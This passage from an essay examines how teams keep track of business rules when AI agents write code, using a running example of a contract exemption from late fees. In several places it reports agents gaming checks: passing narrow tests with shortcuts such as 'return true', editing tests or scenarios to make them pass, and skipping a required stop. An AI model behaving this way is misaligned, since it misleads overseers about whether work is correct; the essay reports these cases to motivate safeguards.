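| Reproduce the fault in a smaller case | No direct test in these studies | Anyone can shrink the case, but somebody must know the right result |
| Propose a different cause | Indirect | Somebody who knows the program, and sometimes the business |
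| Supply the missing rule | Indirect, from experiments on missing information | Somebody who knows the business |
| Switch to another model | Tested for finding errors in review, not for repair | Anyone |
| Write the part by hand | No direct test in these studies | A programmer who understands the code and knows the rule |

A fresh session removes the failed attempts and lets the model start from a different assumption. It worked in Adnan and Kuhn's experiment because the original problem statement contained everything the model needed. In the late-fee example, a new session would begin with the same code, tests and documentation, and the agent would probably guess about dates again.

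In the split-instruction experiments, models had every fact by the last message and still scored far lower than when given a complete instruction. A programmer who learns about the contract after four failed repairs may do better to state the whole problem, including the rule, in a new session than to add the rule to the old conversation. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* supports this, since combining the conversation into one request recovered the entire loss for some ways of retrieving documents. The new request should include what the programmer has established, such as the fee on the customer's invoice, but not the agent's guesses about the cause.

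Returning to the last working version removes the damage left by failed repairs. In the example, the changes from the first two attempts are still in the code after the fourth, so the program counts every customer's overdue days wrongly and charges some customers the old fee. The existing tests may not reveal these errors if they set the number of days directly and only use new invoices. An experiment by Pan and colleagues gives some indirect support for going back, because agents building on their own earlier changes did worse only when the inherited code failed some of the earlier tests.

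But somebody has to decide which version was working. The version that first charged group K passed all the tests, so an agent that returns to the last version with passing tests will stop there. Only a person who knows about the exemption can tell that this version was already wrong.

A smaller case makes that question easier to ask. The programmer could create two identical invoices, both 40 days overdue, one for an ordinary customer and one for a customer in group K. The program charges 30 euros on each. Any programmer or agent can set up this comparison in a few minutes and rule out the dates and amounts as causes. The account manager can say whether the charges should differ, and the answer (30 euros for the ordinary customer, zero for the one in group K) gives the agent an exact target. Oertel and colleagues gave this kind of help to participants whose programs failed the final tests,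 showing them an input with the actual result and the expected result, which an error message usually lacks.

Seven of their participants also said they now ask models for smaller portions of code at a time. This should make it easier to see which portion is wrong, although the experiment didn't test whether it prevents loops.

A programmer can propose a different cause to challenge the assumption that the agent has kept since its first attempt. They might write, "Perhaps the fee depends on the customer. Compare the fees of each customer group before and after the last release." The agent would find that group K paid nothing before the release and 30 euros after it, and the diff would lead it to the deleted condition. A programmer could suggest this comparison without having heard of the contract, but they would still need to ask somebody whether the company had ended the exemption on purpose.

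A different model may make a different first guess, as Song's experiment with reviewers suggests, but the programmer should give it a clean description of the problem. If they paste in the whole failed conversation, the new model may continue from the same four guesses. Switching can't help with the contract unless one of the models happens to output a question about group K.

For somebody who knows the rule, writing the part by hand can be the quickest fix, because the repair is half a line of code. It is much harder for a programmer who has let an agent write the surrounding program and, like the students in Balepur and colleagues' experiment, may not even recognise the code.

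Deciding when to step in is harder than deciding how. Going by Adnan and Kuhn's results, two or three failed repairs is a reasonable limit, but a strong model working on a large program may need more attempts, and some faults justify interrupting after the first. An agent should stop if it edits a test but cannot name the requirement behind the new expected result. A programmer who is about to type "it still fails" again without knowing the correct fee should also stop, and calling the account manager will probably take less time than a fifth repair.

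## How much of a system people need to understand

The programmer who ended the agent's run of four failed repairs needed to know one fact about a contract and almost nothing about the fee code. If that is typical, people could perhaps stop reading code and keep track only of what the business has promised. Some experienced programmers expect this, and a few teams already ship code that no person has read.

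### The case for letting go

In *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*, Haldar accepts Naur's point that losing the theory of a system is dangerous, but objects to treating all forgetting as failure. Startups deliberately take on technical debt because speed matters more to them than tidy code, and people in finance call debt "leverage" because it magnifies both gains and losses. Taking on cognitive debt can also be sensible, provided the team understands the risk.

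Programming has advanced partly by letting people ignore the levels beneath the one they work on. Someone who writes an app in Python can't also keep the operating system, the processor and the physics of its circuits in mind. Haldar concludes that nobody can understand everything, so people should choose which level of the system to study, and how closely, based on the decision they have to make.

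Defenders of unread code also argue that programmers already rely on compilers and libraries whose code they have never seen. They say a company that keeps a good specification could throw its code away and generate it again. They also say that a model can explain any part of a program when somebody needs to understand it, and that each new model makes fewer mistakes than the last.

Haldar thinks agents have reached this point for some kinds of apps but not for most software. Until they reach it for the rest, people have the job Bainbridge warned about, watching for rare failures without the regular practice that would help them recognise one.

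### Teams that ship code nobody reads

*Software Factories, Light and Dark* (Osmani) describes a "dark" software factory as one that ships code no human has read and only machines have checked. The best-known example is at StrongDM, which sells security software that controls who can access a company's systems. Its chief technology officer, McCarthy (2026), writes in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* that people on the team must not write or review code.

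The team first relied on tests, but the agents learned to pass narrow ones with shortcuts such as `return true`. It then wrote scenarios, which describe how a user works with the product from start to finish. The team often keeps these outside the codebase, where the agents can't rewrite them to match their code. A model judges the results, and the team tracks "satisfaction", the share of observed runs that probably satisfy the user. It also built working copies of six outside services, including Slack and Google Docs, so it can run thousands of scenarios an hour.

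McCarthy publishes no satisfaction scores, defect rates or outage figures. The programmer Willison (2026) saw a demonstration, and Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* notes that the three engineers had working demos within three months. This is evidence that the method is fast, but it doesn't show how often customers run into faults.

OpenAI has published more about a similar project. In a post also called *Harness Engineering*, the engineer Ryan Lopopolo describes an internal product of about a million lines, all written by OpenAI's agent Codex within five months. People may review pull requests but don't have to. Other agents review them, and automatic checks enforce rules about which parts of the program may depend on which. Codex can also run the program, record a video of a fault, fix the fault and record a second video of the repaired version.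 People set priorities, turn users' feedback into acceptance criteria and check the outcome.

Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. A team that began with three engineers merged about 1,500 pull requests, and hundreds of OpenAI's staff have used the product. The engineers spent every Friday cleaning up poor code until they had agents do most of the cleanup too. Lopopolo gives no failure rates and writes that nobody yet knows how coherent such a system will remain over several years.

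Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026), a summary of an interview with Lopopolo, reports that this team's output rose from 3.5 to 70 pull requests per engineer per week as the models improved. The starting figure is widely repeated but seems wrong, because OpenAI's own post gives 3.5 per day, which fits the total of 1,500 much better. If the daily figure and the 70 per week are both right, output grew about fourfold, not twentyfold.

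Stanford Law School objects that StrongDM uses models to judge code written by models, so the judge and the writer may miss the same faults. Hiding the scenarios from the coding agent makes cheating harder but doesn't remove this risk. For business logic, it matters more that OpenAI's project started from an empty repository, which can't contain forgotten promises to old customers. And people on both teams still decide what counts as correct. A dark factory could protect group K with a scenario in which a group K customer is 40 days late and pays no fee, but somebody would have to know that the scenario was needed.

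### Compilers and libraries

People who build coding agents often compare them to compilers. One participant interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) said that programmers at first distrusted compilers and wanted to check the machine code, until most of them stopped writing machine code. The participant predicted that "AI will be the same thing."

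A compiler translates from a language with published rules, and its output has to preserve the meaning of the source code. If a compiler turned `>= 30` into `> 30`, anyone could use the language's definition to prove it wrong. When someone asks an AI agent to "simplify the fee code", no such definition settles whether that includes deleting the exemption for group K.

Böckeler, a software developer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, makes the related objection in *I still care about the code* (2025) that language models infer what a person wants and can produce different programs from the same request. The unpredictability seems to me a smaller problem than the inference. A model that always gave the same answer would still have to fill the gaps in the request, and it might delete the exemption every time.

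*When Talk Isn't Code* (2026) tested how models treat such gaps. Fourteen models wrote programs that look up internet addresses. The researchers' specification left out a protection against forged replies that specialists have known about since 2008. With this protection, a program varies the capital letters in each name it sends out and rejects any reply that doesn't repeat them exactly. Thirteen of the models could describe the protection when asked, but none of them had included it, and the matching attack succeeded against all 42 programs.

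The researchers then added one paragraph about the protection to the specification and had the models write the programs again. The attack now succeeded against 13 of 38 programs, still a failure rate that nobody would accept from a compiler. A different attack, which the specification had covered from the start, succeeded against 24% of the programs both times. So the models could add the missing protection but did so only when the specification required it. *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) calls failures caused by unstated requirements "specification-induced", to distinguish them from random errors. The contract with group K is a harder case than the missing protection, because no model could describe the contract even when asked.

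Libraries are a fairer comparison, since their descriptions have gaps too. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* points out that programmers rarely read a library's code. They rely on a short description and many unwritten assumptions about how the code behaves, which an update can break within days. When an agent writes the code, it is the agent that has to guess, and it guesses what the programmer wants.

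A popular library also has thousands of users who find and report its faults, while only one company uses the late-fee code. That company can reasonably trust an agent's code for sorting a list or parsing a date without reading it, because anybody can tell whether it works, but it can't do the same with code that carries out the company's own promises.

### Regenerating a program from its specification

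The most careful case for disposable code comes from the software engineer Chad Fowler (not Martin Fowler, who described the layers of business software). In *When Does a Specification Become a Program?*, Fowler (2026) asks what a company would have to keep if it deleted a program and generated a new one. His answer includes the program's requirements, the tests that check them, the obligations between the program's parts and the record of how the program came to be the way it is. A company that keeps all this can replace the code whenever it likes.

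Chad Fowler admits never having seen a substantial production system that can do this fully. Old code contains lessons that nobody recorded elsewhere. In one example from the essay, an agent regenerates a program but leaves an odd instruction out of a database query, which makes the query extremely slow. Somebody had added the instruction three years earlier after finding that the database handled certain data badly. The condition for group K would disappear in the same way.

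Gabriella Gonzalez tested regeneration in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026). OpenAI had published a specification for Symphony, a program that coordinates coding agents, and invited readers to have an agent build it in any programming language. Gonzalez had Claude Code build it in Haskell. The resulting program had several bugs, and even when it ran without error messages, it made no progress on the simple task of creating an empty repository. The specification was already a sixth as long as OpenAI's own version, and parts of it were close to code. Gonzalez concludes that any specification precise enough to generate a program reliably will turn into code.

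This was one attempt with an early 2026 model, in a less common language, and a newer model would probably do better. The specification could improve too. According to Tessl, OpenAI's team had one agent derive the specification from the finished program, a second build a new program from it, and a third compare the two programs and correct the specification. They repeated this until agents could reliably reproduce the original from the specification. *AfterVibe* (2026) describes a similar method for turning a conversation with a model into a specification, and notes that a vague conversation yields a weak specification however often the system refines it.

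Comparing a new program with the old one can show what the old code did, including the exemption for group K, but not why. In *The Specification Is Not a Document*, Chad Fowler (2026) recommends regenerating code as a test, because any difference in behaviour exposes knowledge the company didn't realise it had. If the late-fee program were already live, the company would discover the difference through 120 wrong invoices. It could instead run both versions on last year's invoices and ask somebody about every difference.

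### Explanations and better models

Another argument is that people won't need to remember how a program works if a model can explain it in seconds. This is largely right for questions about what code does. But when asked why the code does it, a model may invent a reason, such as the "premium customers" of group K. Such an explanation helps only a person who can judge it, and people also have to think to ask for one.

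Chad Fowler argues that a model can infer from the records how a program behaves, but only a person with authority can decide whether that behavior is required. Suppose the contract allows 60 days for refunds, the company's policy allows 30 and the program allows 45. A model could find all three numbers, but somebody at the company has to choose which one should apply.

The hardest argument to answer is that the models will improve, because they have already overtaken many predictions about their limits. A better model will break fewer of the rules it has access to, and it may recognise that an unexplained exemption probably has a reason. But Lopopolo writes that anything an agent can't access while it runs effectively doesn't exist for it, including knowledge in people's heads. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees often had to ask a developer why code was written a certain way, and complained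 that "the model has no way to ask."

Companies can have agents pause and refer missing knowledge to people, which 83.5% of respondents rated effective in the survey that accompanied these interviews. As models improve, agents may become very good at asking about group K, and companies will then need someone who can answer.

### Agent builders who put off understanding

Lyu and colleagues' study is the best available account of what happens when skilled teams leave the code to agents. Between February and May 2026, they interviewed 20 professional builders of coding agents or similar tools from 12 organisations, then surveyed 80 other builders about the findings. Fifteen of the interviewees worked at large technology companies. Eighteen used such agents in their daily work, and one had submitted perhaps 100,000 lines in six months without writing any of them.

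These teams knowingly accepted code they didn't understand. Agents produced changes of 10,000 or 20,000 lines, where a week's work had once been a few hundred, and some people gave up reading them. The code ran and the teams had deadlines, so they planned to understand it later. "I know there is a landmine in the AI-generated code," one interviewee said, adding that there was no choice but to keep going. Lyu and colleagues call this comprehension debt. It is cognitive debt that a team takes on knowingly, as Haldar recommends.

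The consequences were more troublesome than Haldar's comparison with finance suggests. One interviewee later wanted to restructure such code but did not know how to begin. Another described a backlog of unreviewed pull requests. When bugs appeared in code that nobody understood, some developers had an agent diagnose and fix them, then ran the existing tests to check the fix. Lyu and colleagues observe that this works around the debt without reducing it and makes the team more dependent on AI.

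Only 53.9% of the builders surveyed rated that practice effective, the lowest figure for any of the 12 practices in the survey. Writing down recurring knowledge, such as old constraints, in instructions that agents can reuse got 83.8%. Keeping the means to regenerate software, so that nobody has to preserve a particular version of the code, got 67.1%. That last figure partly reflects respondents' hopes, because the idea came from one interviewee's vision of the future.

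The study records opinions and incidents but doesn't measure outages or costs, so it can't show whether these teams made a bad trade-off. Its participants sell or build coding agents, which gives them a reason to be optimistic and makes their complaints more credible. Most of them also work on new products at companies with many programmers. An ordinary company that had an agent fix the late fee and trusted the existing tests would keep overcharging group K, because one of those tests requires the wrong fee.

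### Which knowledge each task needs

A person can understand a system in at least three ways. They may know the rules and the reasons for them, such as the promise to group K. They may know the structure, meaning which programs calculate fees, write reminder letters and issue refunds, and how these programs depend on one another. Or they may know the code line by line. A company needs different amounts of each kind of understanding for different tasks.

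| Task | Rules and reasons | Structure | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what the business wants | Essential | A rough idea, to judge what a change will affect | Not needed |
| Answering a customer or regulator | Essential | Enough to find out which program made the charge | Rarely needed, since an agent can look them up |
| Approving a change to the late fee | Essential for every rule the change could affect | Which other programs use the fee | The changed lines, or a clear list of which customers will pay what |
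| Handling an incident | What should have happened | Essential, especially what is safe to switch off | The faulty part, which people can read with an agent's help |

The first column is the only one that every task requires, at least in part. That knowledge is also the hardest for an agent to recover from the files. Knowing the structure matters most when people have to act quickly. At Knight Capital, nobody had to know the Power Peg code by heart, but somebody needed to know that the old function was still on the servers and that the new orders could start it.

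People can probably give up most line-by-line knowledge. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, students who had used an agent often failed to recognise their own code, yet predicted the effect of changes about as well as the other students. This is only one result, from small web pages, but it suggests people can know what a program does without knowing what its code looks like.

The levels overlap, though. A single character of code determines whether the fee is due on day 30 or day 31, but the due date is also a business rule that a customer may dispute. Someone at the company has to choose the day, and they can do so from an example invoice without reading the code.

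No one person needs to know everything in the table. The account manager can know the promise, a senior programmer can know the structure, and an agent can supply the lines of code, as long as the account manager hears about changes to the fee before they go live.

### A test by risk

Böckeler decides how closely to look at a piece of generated code by first asking when you would be comfortable releasing a change of 1,000 or 5,000 lines if you were on call for the application. The answer depends on three factors. Impact is the damage a mistake would do. Probability is the chance of a mistake, given the difficulty of the task, the tools and the information the model has. Detectability is the chance that somebody will catch the mistake. The table applies these factors to three invented cases.

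| | Throwaway prototype | Internal sales report | Late-fee code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | Low, because the team will delete it | Moderate, because managers may act on a wrong total | High, because the company overcharges customers and breaks a contract |
| Probability | Perhaps high, but it hardly matters | Low for simple sums, higher if "sales" has a special meaning | High wherever rules are unwritten |
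| Detectability | High, since people try it out at once | Good, if somebody compares it with the accounts | Low, since the program reports no error |
| What to check | Whether it works | The definitions and a few totals | Every change to who pays what, with somebody who knows the contracts |

Practitioners who disagree about other aspects of AI largely agree on which software people need to read. Ewerlöf (2026), in *Coding is NOT solved*, says people needn't read software such as personal tools, proofs of concept and throwaway automation, but should read it in fields such as finance and healthcare. Ewerlöf also considers scale, since a small error does great damage when it reaches many customers, and containment, which limits how far a failure can spread. *The bottleneck isn't writing code anymore. It's understanding it*, from threedots.tech, describes a developer who often doesn't read generated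 code for screens, but keeps it separate from critical code and reads that. The code for the late fee might be only two lines in a change of 5,000, so this separation saves a reader a great deal of work.

Böckeler thinks people should at least stay on top of the test code. Anybody who did, and who knew the contract, could have seen that the later test was wrong to charge a group K customer 30 euros. But reading the tests wouldn't have exposed the problem in the original pull request, because they didn't mention group K.

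The test has the same weakness as sorting pull requests by risk, since the late-fee change looks safe to anyone who doesn't know about the contract. Rating parts of the program is therefore more reliable than rating individual changes. But a rating can go out of date, for instance when a company starts using the prototype to send real invoices.

### What a regulator expects a manager to explain

British financial services companies can't settle these questions entirely by themselves. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026) explains that the Senior Managers Regime makes named individuals responsible for regulated activities and requires them to take reasonable steps to prevent breaches. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, regulators can act against a manager who failed to take the steps reasonably expected of them to prevent or stop a breach.

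The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises these firms, expects them to hand more decisions to machines. Its *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) predicts that AI will "execute decisions within agreed parameters". The review found that "the overall regulatory framework remains sound" (quoted in Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*) and doesn't propose separate rules for AI. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the FCA reminded firms using AI agents that the business and its senior managers remain responsible for the firm's obligations.

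According to HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026), managers have to show that they understood and controlled the risks in their area. Some in the industry called it unduly burdensome to hold managers accountable for AI systems they don't fully understand, but the FCA considers it reasonable.

It is less clear how much detail this requires. Members of Parliament asked the FCA for practical guidance on the level of assurance it expects from senior managers. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, collects examples of good and poor practice from its supervision and its work with firms. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the publication explained little about what the regulator expects.

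The legal test concerns risks and reasonable steps, so it probably doesn't require a manager to explain code line by line. Suppose the company with the late fee were a lender under this regime. After the wrong charges, the responsible manager would have to explain which customers had been promised an exemption, who had to approve changes to fees, how the firm checked that a new release kept the firm's promises, and what it did after the first complaint. They could leave the code to a programmer or an agent. But if nobody had told them about the contract, they would struggle to show that they had understood the risk, and a record that an AI reviewer had approved the change wouldn't show that they had.

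## Ways to keep the rules known and written down

The manager in that example could have answered the regulator if somebody had written down the promise to group K, or if the firm had routinely asked the account manager about changes to fees. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, which Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues published in October 2026, reviews 76 sources, most of them articles by practitioners, that suggest ways to preserve such knowledge.

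### What practitioners recommend

The reviewers found sources by searching Google and the sites where programmers publish, following references, adding articles they had already saved and asking Claude Fable 5.1 for more. Of the 135 candidates, 92 met their criteria, and 76 of those passed a quality check. For the quality check, the reviewers scored each source from 0 to 2 on its author's authority, its evidence, its objectivity, its date and its purpose, and kept those with at least 5 points out of 10. A recent article by a well-known engineer who wants to inform readers gets 6 points for authority, date and purpose alone, so it could pass without any evidence.

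The sources advise developers to merge only code they can explain, keep changes small enough to review in one sitting and record the reasons for each change. Teams that have already lost track of their software should hold walkthroughs, work in pairs and rotate who is responsible for which code.

The review by Tavantzis and colleagues is a good record of what practitioners advise, but it doesn't show that the advice works, because they didn't compare teams that followed it with teams that didn't. They also don't report how many sources recommend each practice, because the writers aren't a representative sample. Many of the writers were responding to a February 2026 blog post by Storey, a co-author of the review. The reviewers left out sources that only repeated Storey's position, but agreement among the remaining writers is still weaker evidence than if they had reached the same view independently.

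### A decision record for the late fee

The sentence about the contract would fit in a decision record. *Lore* (2026) credits the programmer Michael Nygard with making such records popular in 2011, in a format with a title, the context, the decision and its consequences. One for group K might read:

```
Decision: Customers in group K pay no late fee
Reason:   Our contract promises that they never will
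Rejected: Charging the fee and refunding it on request
Effect:   Fee code and reminder letters must exempt group K
Review:   When the contract ends or changes
Ask:      The account manager for group K
```

The account manager has to supply the reason but doesn't have to write it down. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) describes a coding agent that interviews the user, one question per message, and then records one decision with its consequences, the rejected alternatives and an event that should prompt a review. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026) reports on a focus group of software architects who also had AI draft their records but insisted on human judgment about the reasons.

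A decision record can help protect the exemption only if the person or agent changing the fee code opens it, so the code needs a comment that points to the record. Records also go out of date, because they are separate files that nobody has to update when the code changes. *Context Matters* (2026) cites a study of more than 900 repositories in which about half had fewer than five records, which suggests that many teams stop writing them after a first attempt.

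*Lore* proposes putting the reasons in commit messages, which stay attached to the change they explain. It notes that decision records mostly cover large choices, such as which database to use, and that teams lose the far more numerous small ones. The exemption for group K is one of these small choices. But nobody can update an old commit message when the contract ends, so a reader would still have to check whether the promise holds.

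People can check a reason once it is written down. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) describes a record for a tool that the paper's author maintains, which frees disk space. The first draft recommended turning an option off by default. A collaborator checked the code and found that the option had been off since 2022. The final record keeps both the mistaken recommendation and the correction. Similarly, an account manager who read "group K are premium customers" in a record could correct it if it was wrong.

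### Decision tables and executable specifications

A decision table lists every combination of conditions and the result for each.

| Customer | Days overdue | Late fee |
|---|---|---|
| Not in group K | 0 to 29 | None |
| Not in group K | 30 or more | 30 euros |
| In group K | 0 to 29 | None |
| In group K | 30 or more | None |

Somebody in the finance department could write this table and check it without reading code. To fill in the last row, they have to decide what group K pays, and the table specifies whether day 30 counts. It has no room for reasons, though, and it omits any condition its writer didn't think of, such as whether the customer disputes the invoice. Adding that condition would double the table to eight rows, and ten yes-or-no conditions would need 1,024 rows, so tables suit rules with few conditions. A table in a document is out of date as soon as somebody changes the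 rule only in the code. If the program reads its fees from the table, the two can't differ, but a typing mistake in the table affects customers immediately.

An executable specification turns one row into an example that a machine can run. *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) describes a common notation in which each scenario has a starting point, an event and an expected result:

```
Scenario: A customer in group K never pays a late fee
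  Given a customer in group K
  And an invoice for 100 euros that is 40 days overdue
  When the program updates overdue invoices
  Then the customer owes 100 euros
```

Tools such as Cucumber run these sentences as tests. If an agent deletes the exemption, the customer owes 130 euros and the test fails. The test checks the whole amount, so it would also fail if the company replaced the fee with interest and forgot to exempt group K. But it would still pass if the exemption stopped working after 60 days.

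The account manager should write or at least approve the expected amount. An agent can draft the scenario, but *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) warns that AI-written scenarios may reflect a model's training data rather than the special cases of a particular business, and group K is a special case.

An outdated executable specification is easier to notice than an outdated document. When the contract ends and the company starts charging group K, the scenario fails even though the code is right. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a check shows that code and specification disagree, but not which of them is wrong. An agent told to make all tests pass might edit the scenario without finding out. The company can prevent this by requiring the account manager's approval for any change to the scenario file.

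### Checking a property on many invoices

A scenario covers a single invoice, while a property-based test checks a general statement on many invoices that the computer generates. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, write the idea like this:

∀x ∈ X: pre(x) ⇒ P(x, f(x))

In words, for every input x that is valid (pre), the result f(x) of the program must have the property P. There are usually too many inputs to try them all. A generator therefore picks some valid ones, and a check called the oracle decides whether each result is acceptable. With Hypothesis, a Python library for such tests, the rule for group K might look like this:

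```
@given(days=st.integers(0, 3650), amount=st.integers(1, 10000))
def test_group_k_pays_no_late_fee(days, amount):
    invoice = make_invoice("K", days, amount)
    update_overdue(invoice)
    assert invoice.total == amount
```

Hypothesis tries 100 inputs by default. If the exemption is gone, the test fails, and Hypothesis searches for the simplest failing case, which here is an invoice for 1 euro that is 30 days overdue. The test would also catch an exemption that stops after 60 days.

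Errors that affect few inputs are more likely to go undetected. If a mistake affected only one of the 3,651 possible days, 100 days picked uniformly at random would have about a 2.7% chance of including it. In *PROGRESS* (2026), automatically generated properties caught 58% of 562 planted bugs, but only 20% of those that altered a boundary, such as by replacing `>=` with `>`. A company should therefore add ordinary examples for days 29 and 30. It also needs a second property for its other customers, because a program that never charged anybody would pass the test above.

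A test can miss an error if its oracle relies on the code being tested. Suppose the last line compared the total with `amount + late_fee(invoice)`. If an agent deleted the exemption from `late_fee`, both sides would rise by 30 euros and the test would still pass. Canedo (2026), in *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, found this flaw in tests for an air traffic control simulator. One planted error made an aircraft's holding pattern 24% too narrow. The test allowed a deviation of only 6%, but it passed because it used the same faulty code to calculate the expected width. After Canedo took the expected width from published procedures, the tests caught 8 more of the 46 errors planted in that part of the program. For group K, the expected amount should come from the contract.

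Property checks work best alongside ordinary tests. Canedo cites a study of 40 Python projects by Ravi and Coblenz, in which ordinary tests caught 1,365 planted errors and property tests caught another 245 that the ordinary tests missed.

Models can write useful property checks for documented rules. Naziri and colleagues had an agent test ten widely used programs, including the database PostgreSQL. Maintainers confirmed 65 new bugs that its tests had found, and in 78% of the tests, the property came from the program's documentation. Without documentation, a model has to infer the rule from the code. *PROGRESS* discarded 64 of 880 properties because the original code violated them. That makes sense if the original code is correct, but in an invoicing program that had already lost the exemption, it would discard the true rule about group K.

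### Keeping business rules in their own part of the code

These checks are easier to write if the fee rule is a small function of its own:

```
def late_fee(group, days_overdue):
    if group == "K":
        return 0  # contract, see decision record
    return 30 if days_overdue >= 30 else 0
```

A test can call this function thousands of times without a database or an invoice form. The company can also require a named person to approve every change to the folder that contains such functions. These are the practical benefits of the separate layer for business logic that Martin Fowler described. The layer may help agents too, since the agent in the shopping mall study kept far more of the rules from well-organised code than of those scattered behind forms.

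Moving old rules into one place takes time, and a programmer could lose the exemption while doing it. The separation also tends to break down. A programmer in a hurry may put a new fee rule in the code for reminder letters, and colleagues who trust the rules folder will then assume it contains every rule.

### Writing the specification first

With specification-first tools, developers and agents write a specification, a plan and a list of tasks before any code. Agarwal and colleagues studied this approach through 21 interviews, discussions on Reddit and 266 public repositories. Most interviewees found that agents worked more reliably with a specification, though they couldn't separate this benefit from improvements in the models. One team on Reddit found that specification-first work used two to three times as many tokens as prompting the agent directly and took about twice as long. The team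 couldn't prove that it improved the code.

Part of the benefit may come from the discussion. Some participants worked out what they wanted only while correcting the agent's draft. In one company, a product owner who read the specifications told a developer, "Now I see what my developers are doing." An account manager who read them might notice that group K was missing.

Many developers read specifications only in part or have another model review them. In the repositories, 98.3% of the specification files with a recorded history had a single author, and bots wrote 68.5% of the comments on them. Specifications often include details such as function names, which go out of date sooner than the rules they describe. Most developers also skip the process for small tasks, which would include a ticket to raise the late fee and simplify its code.

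*The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) compared repositories by the quality of their specifications. Bug fixes made up 11.8% of commits in the best third and 20.4% in the worst third. But the median number of contributors was also four times as high in the best third, so larger or better-run projects may just have better specifications.

Approval steps can become a formality for agents as well as people. Abdo and Brom used their own workflow for nine pieces of work, including software and books. The agent was supposed to stop whenever it found a change that wasn't declared in any of its tasks. It recorded such changes in 11 of 247 checks but stopped in only four of those 11. Most of the changes were harmless because they came from the researchers' own requests or from the computer's environment, but the agent still failed to enforce the rule. The study had no comparison group,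 so it can't show whether the workflow improved the results.

### Explaining a change before merging it

Comprehension gates have better evidence behind them. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) tested one in a randomised experiment in which 78 novice programmers had 90 minutes to build a web application for choosing courses. A third worked without AI, a third used Claude 3.5 Sonnet freely, and the rest used the same model but had to explain each block of generated code before they could insert it. GPT-4o scored each explanation from 1 to 5 and accepted scores of 3 or more, which required participants to explain why the code worked and not just what it did. For lower scores, it asked a few guiding questions and the participant tried again.

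Sankaranarayanan then switched off the AI and planted a fault in each program. The program no longer waited for the database to confirm that a student had joined a course, so the course could vanish when the user reloaded the page. Participants had 30 minutes to repair the fault.

| | No AI | Free use of AI | AI with a gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average building time | 88 minutes | 48 minutes | 65 minutes |
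| Average score of the program | 65% | 92% | 89% |
| People who repaired the fault | 18 of 26 (69%) | 6 of 26 (23%) | 16 of 26 (62%) |

The gate added about 16 minutes and more than doubled the share of AI users who could repair the fault. The effect would probably be smaller elsewhere. The gate's standard question was how the code handled "state updates" (changes to the data the program is working with), and the planted fault was in a state update, so the gate directed people's attention to the part they would later have to repair. The participants were also beginners, and they made the repair straight after building the program. Sankaranarayanan acknowledges that the interruption itself may have contributed to the effect.

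Six free users repaired the fault without a gate. They had asked the model for explanations 4.2 times on average, compared with 0.4 times for the other free users. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) quotes a student who rewrote generated code until they understood it, and only then used it. Merely retyping generated code didn't help people in Shen and Tamkin's experiment.

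Developers can also easily treat a gate as a formality. In 62% of the rejected explanations, participants only repeated their request or the names in the code. In a company, a developer could have another model write the explanation, and a busy colleague might accept one as vague as "simplifies the fee logic".

Even a sincere explanation might not protect group K. A programmer could correctly explain that the shortened code charges 30 euros from day 30, and any examiner would accept the answer. For business logic, it would be better to ask who will pay a different amount after the change and who agreed to that. To answer, the programmer would have to notice the deleted condition and call the account manager.

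### Quizzes and audits

A team can also use a quiz as its gate, and models can write the questions. For *VibeJam* (2026), GPT-5.2 wrote 27 questions about websites that people had built with agents, and the researchers found all 27 accurate. The builders scored 76% overall, where guessing would score 50%. They scored 87.5% on questions about their sites' features and 62.5% on questions about the functions in the code. Balepur and colleagues also checked samples of the model-written questions in their experiment and found few problems. But a model that has only the code can't mark an answer about the contract.

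People may put off reading code until they see the questions about it. The experiment in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) kept the code on the screen, but discouraged this delay by allowing only two to three minutes to answer four questions. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) scores understanding of the process separately from understanding of the solution, so people can't hide a poor grasp of the code by describing fluently how they worked with the agent.

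These studies used quizzes to measure understanding, so they don't show that a quiz before merging prevents faults. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), nobody has evaluated whether the learning modes added to AI assistants in mid-2025 close the comprehension gap.

If quizzing people on every change takes too long, a company could quiz them on a sample. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes this for companies that develop AI. An auditor chooses a piece of work and questions the people responsible for it for up to 90 minutes. Those people may use AI to find and display the work but not to answer the questions, and at least one of them must know the answer to each important question. The auditor asks unplanned follow-up questions to expose rehearsed answers. A failed audit pauses every release that depends on the work.

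The number of audits needed depends on how common the problem is. If a share f of the work would fail an audit, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 25%, nine audits give a chance of over 90%. At 5%, the same chance requires 45 audits, or up to 67.5 hours of meetings. Random audits can therefore show that a team has lost track of much of its software, but they will probably miss a single forgotten promise. The company should therefore select the fee code for audit deliberately instead of leaving it to chance.

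The proposal is untested. To support it, Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more carefully and relied less on automation.

### Team habits

Tavantzis and colleagues also list practices that sources recommend from experience, without trials to support them.

| Practice | Cost | How it can become a formality |
|---|---|---|
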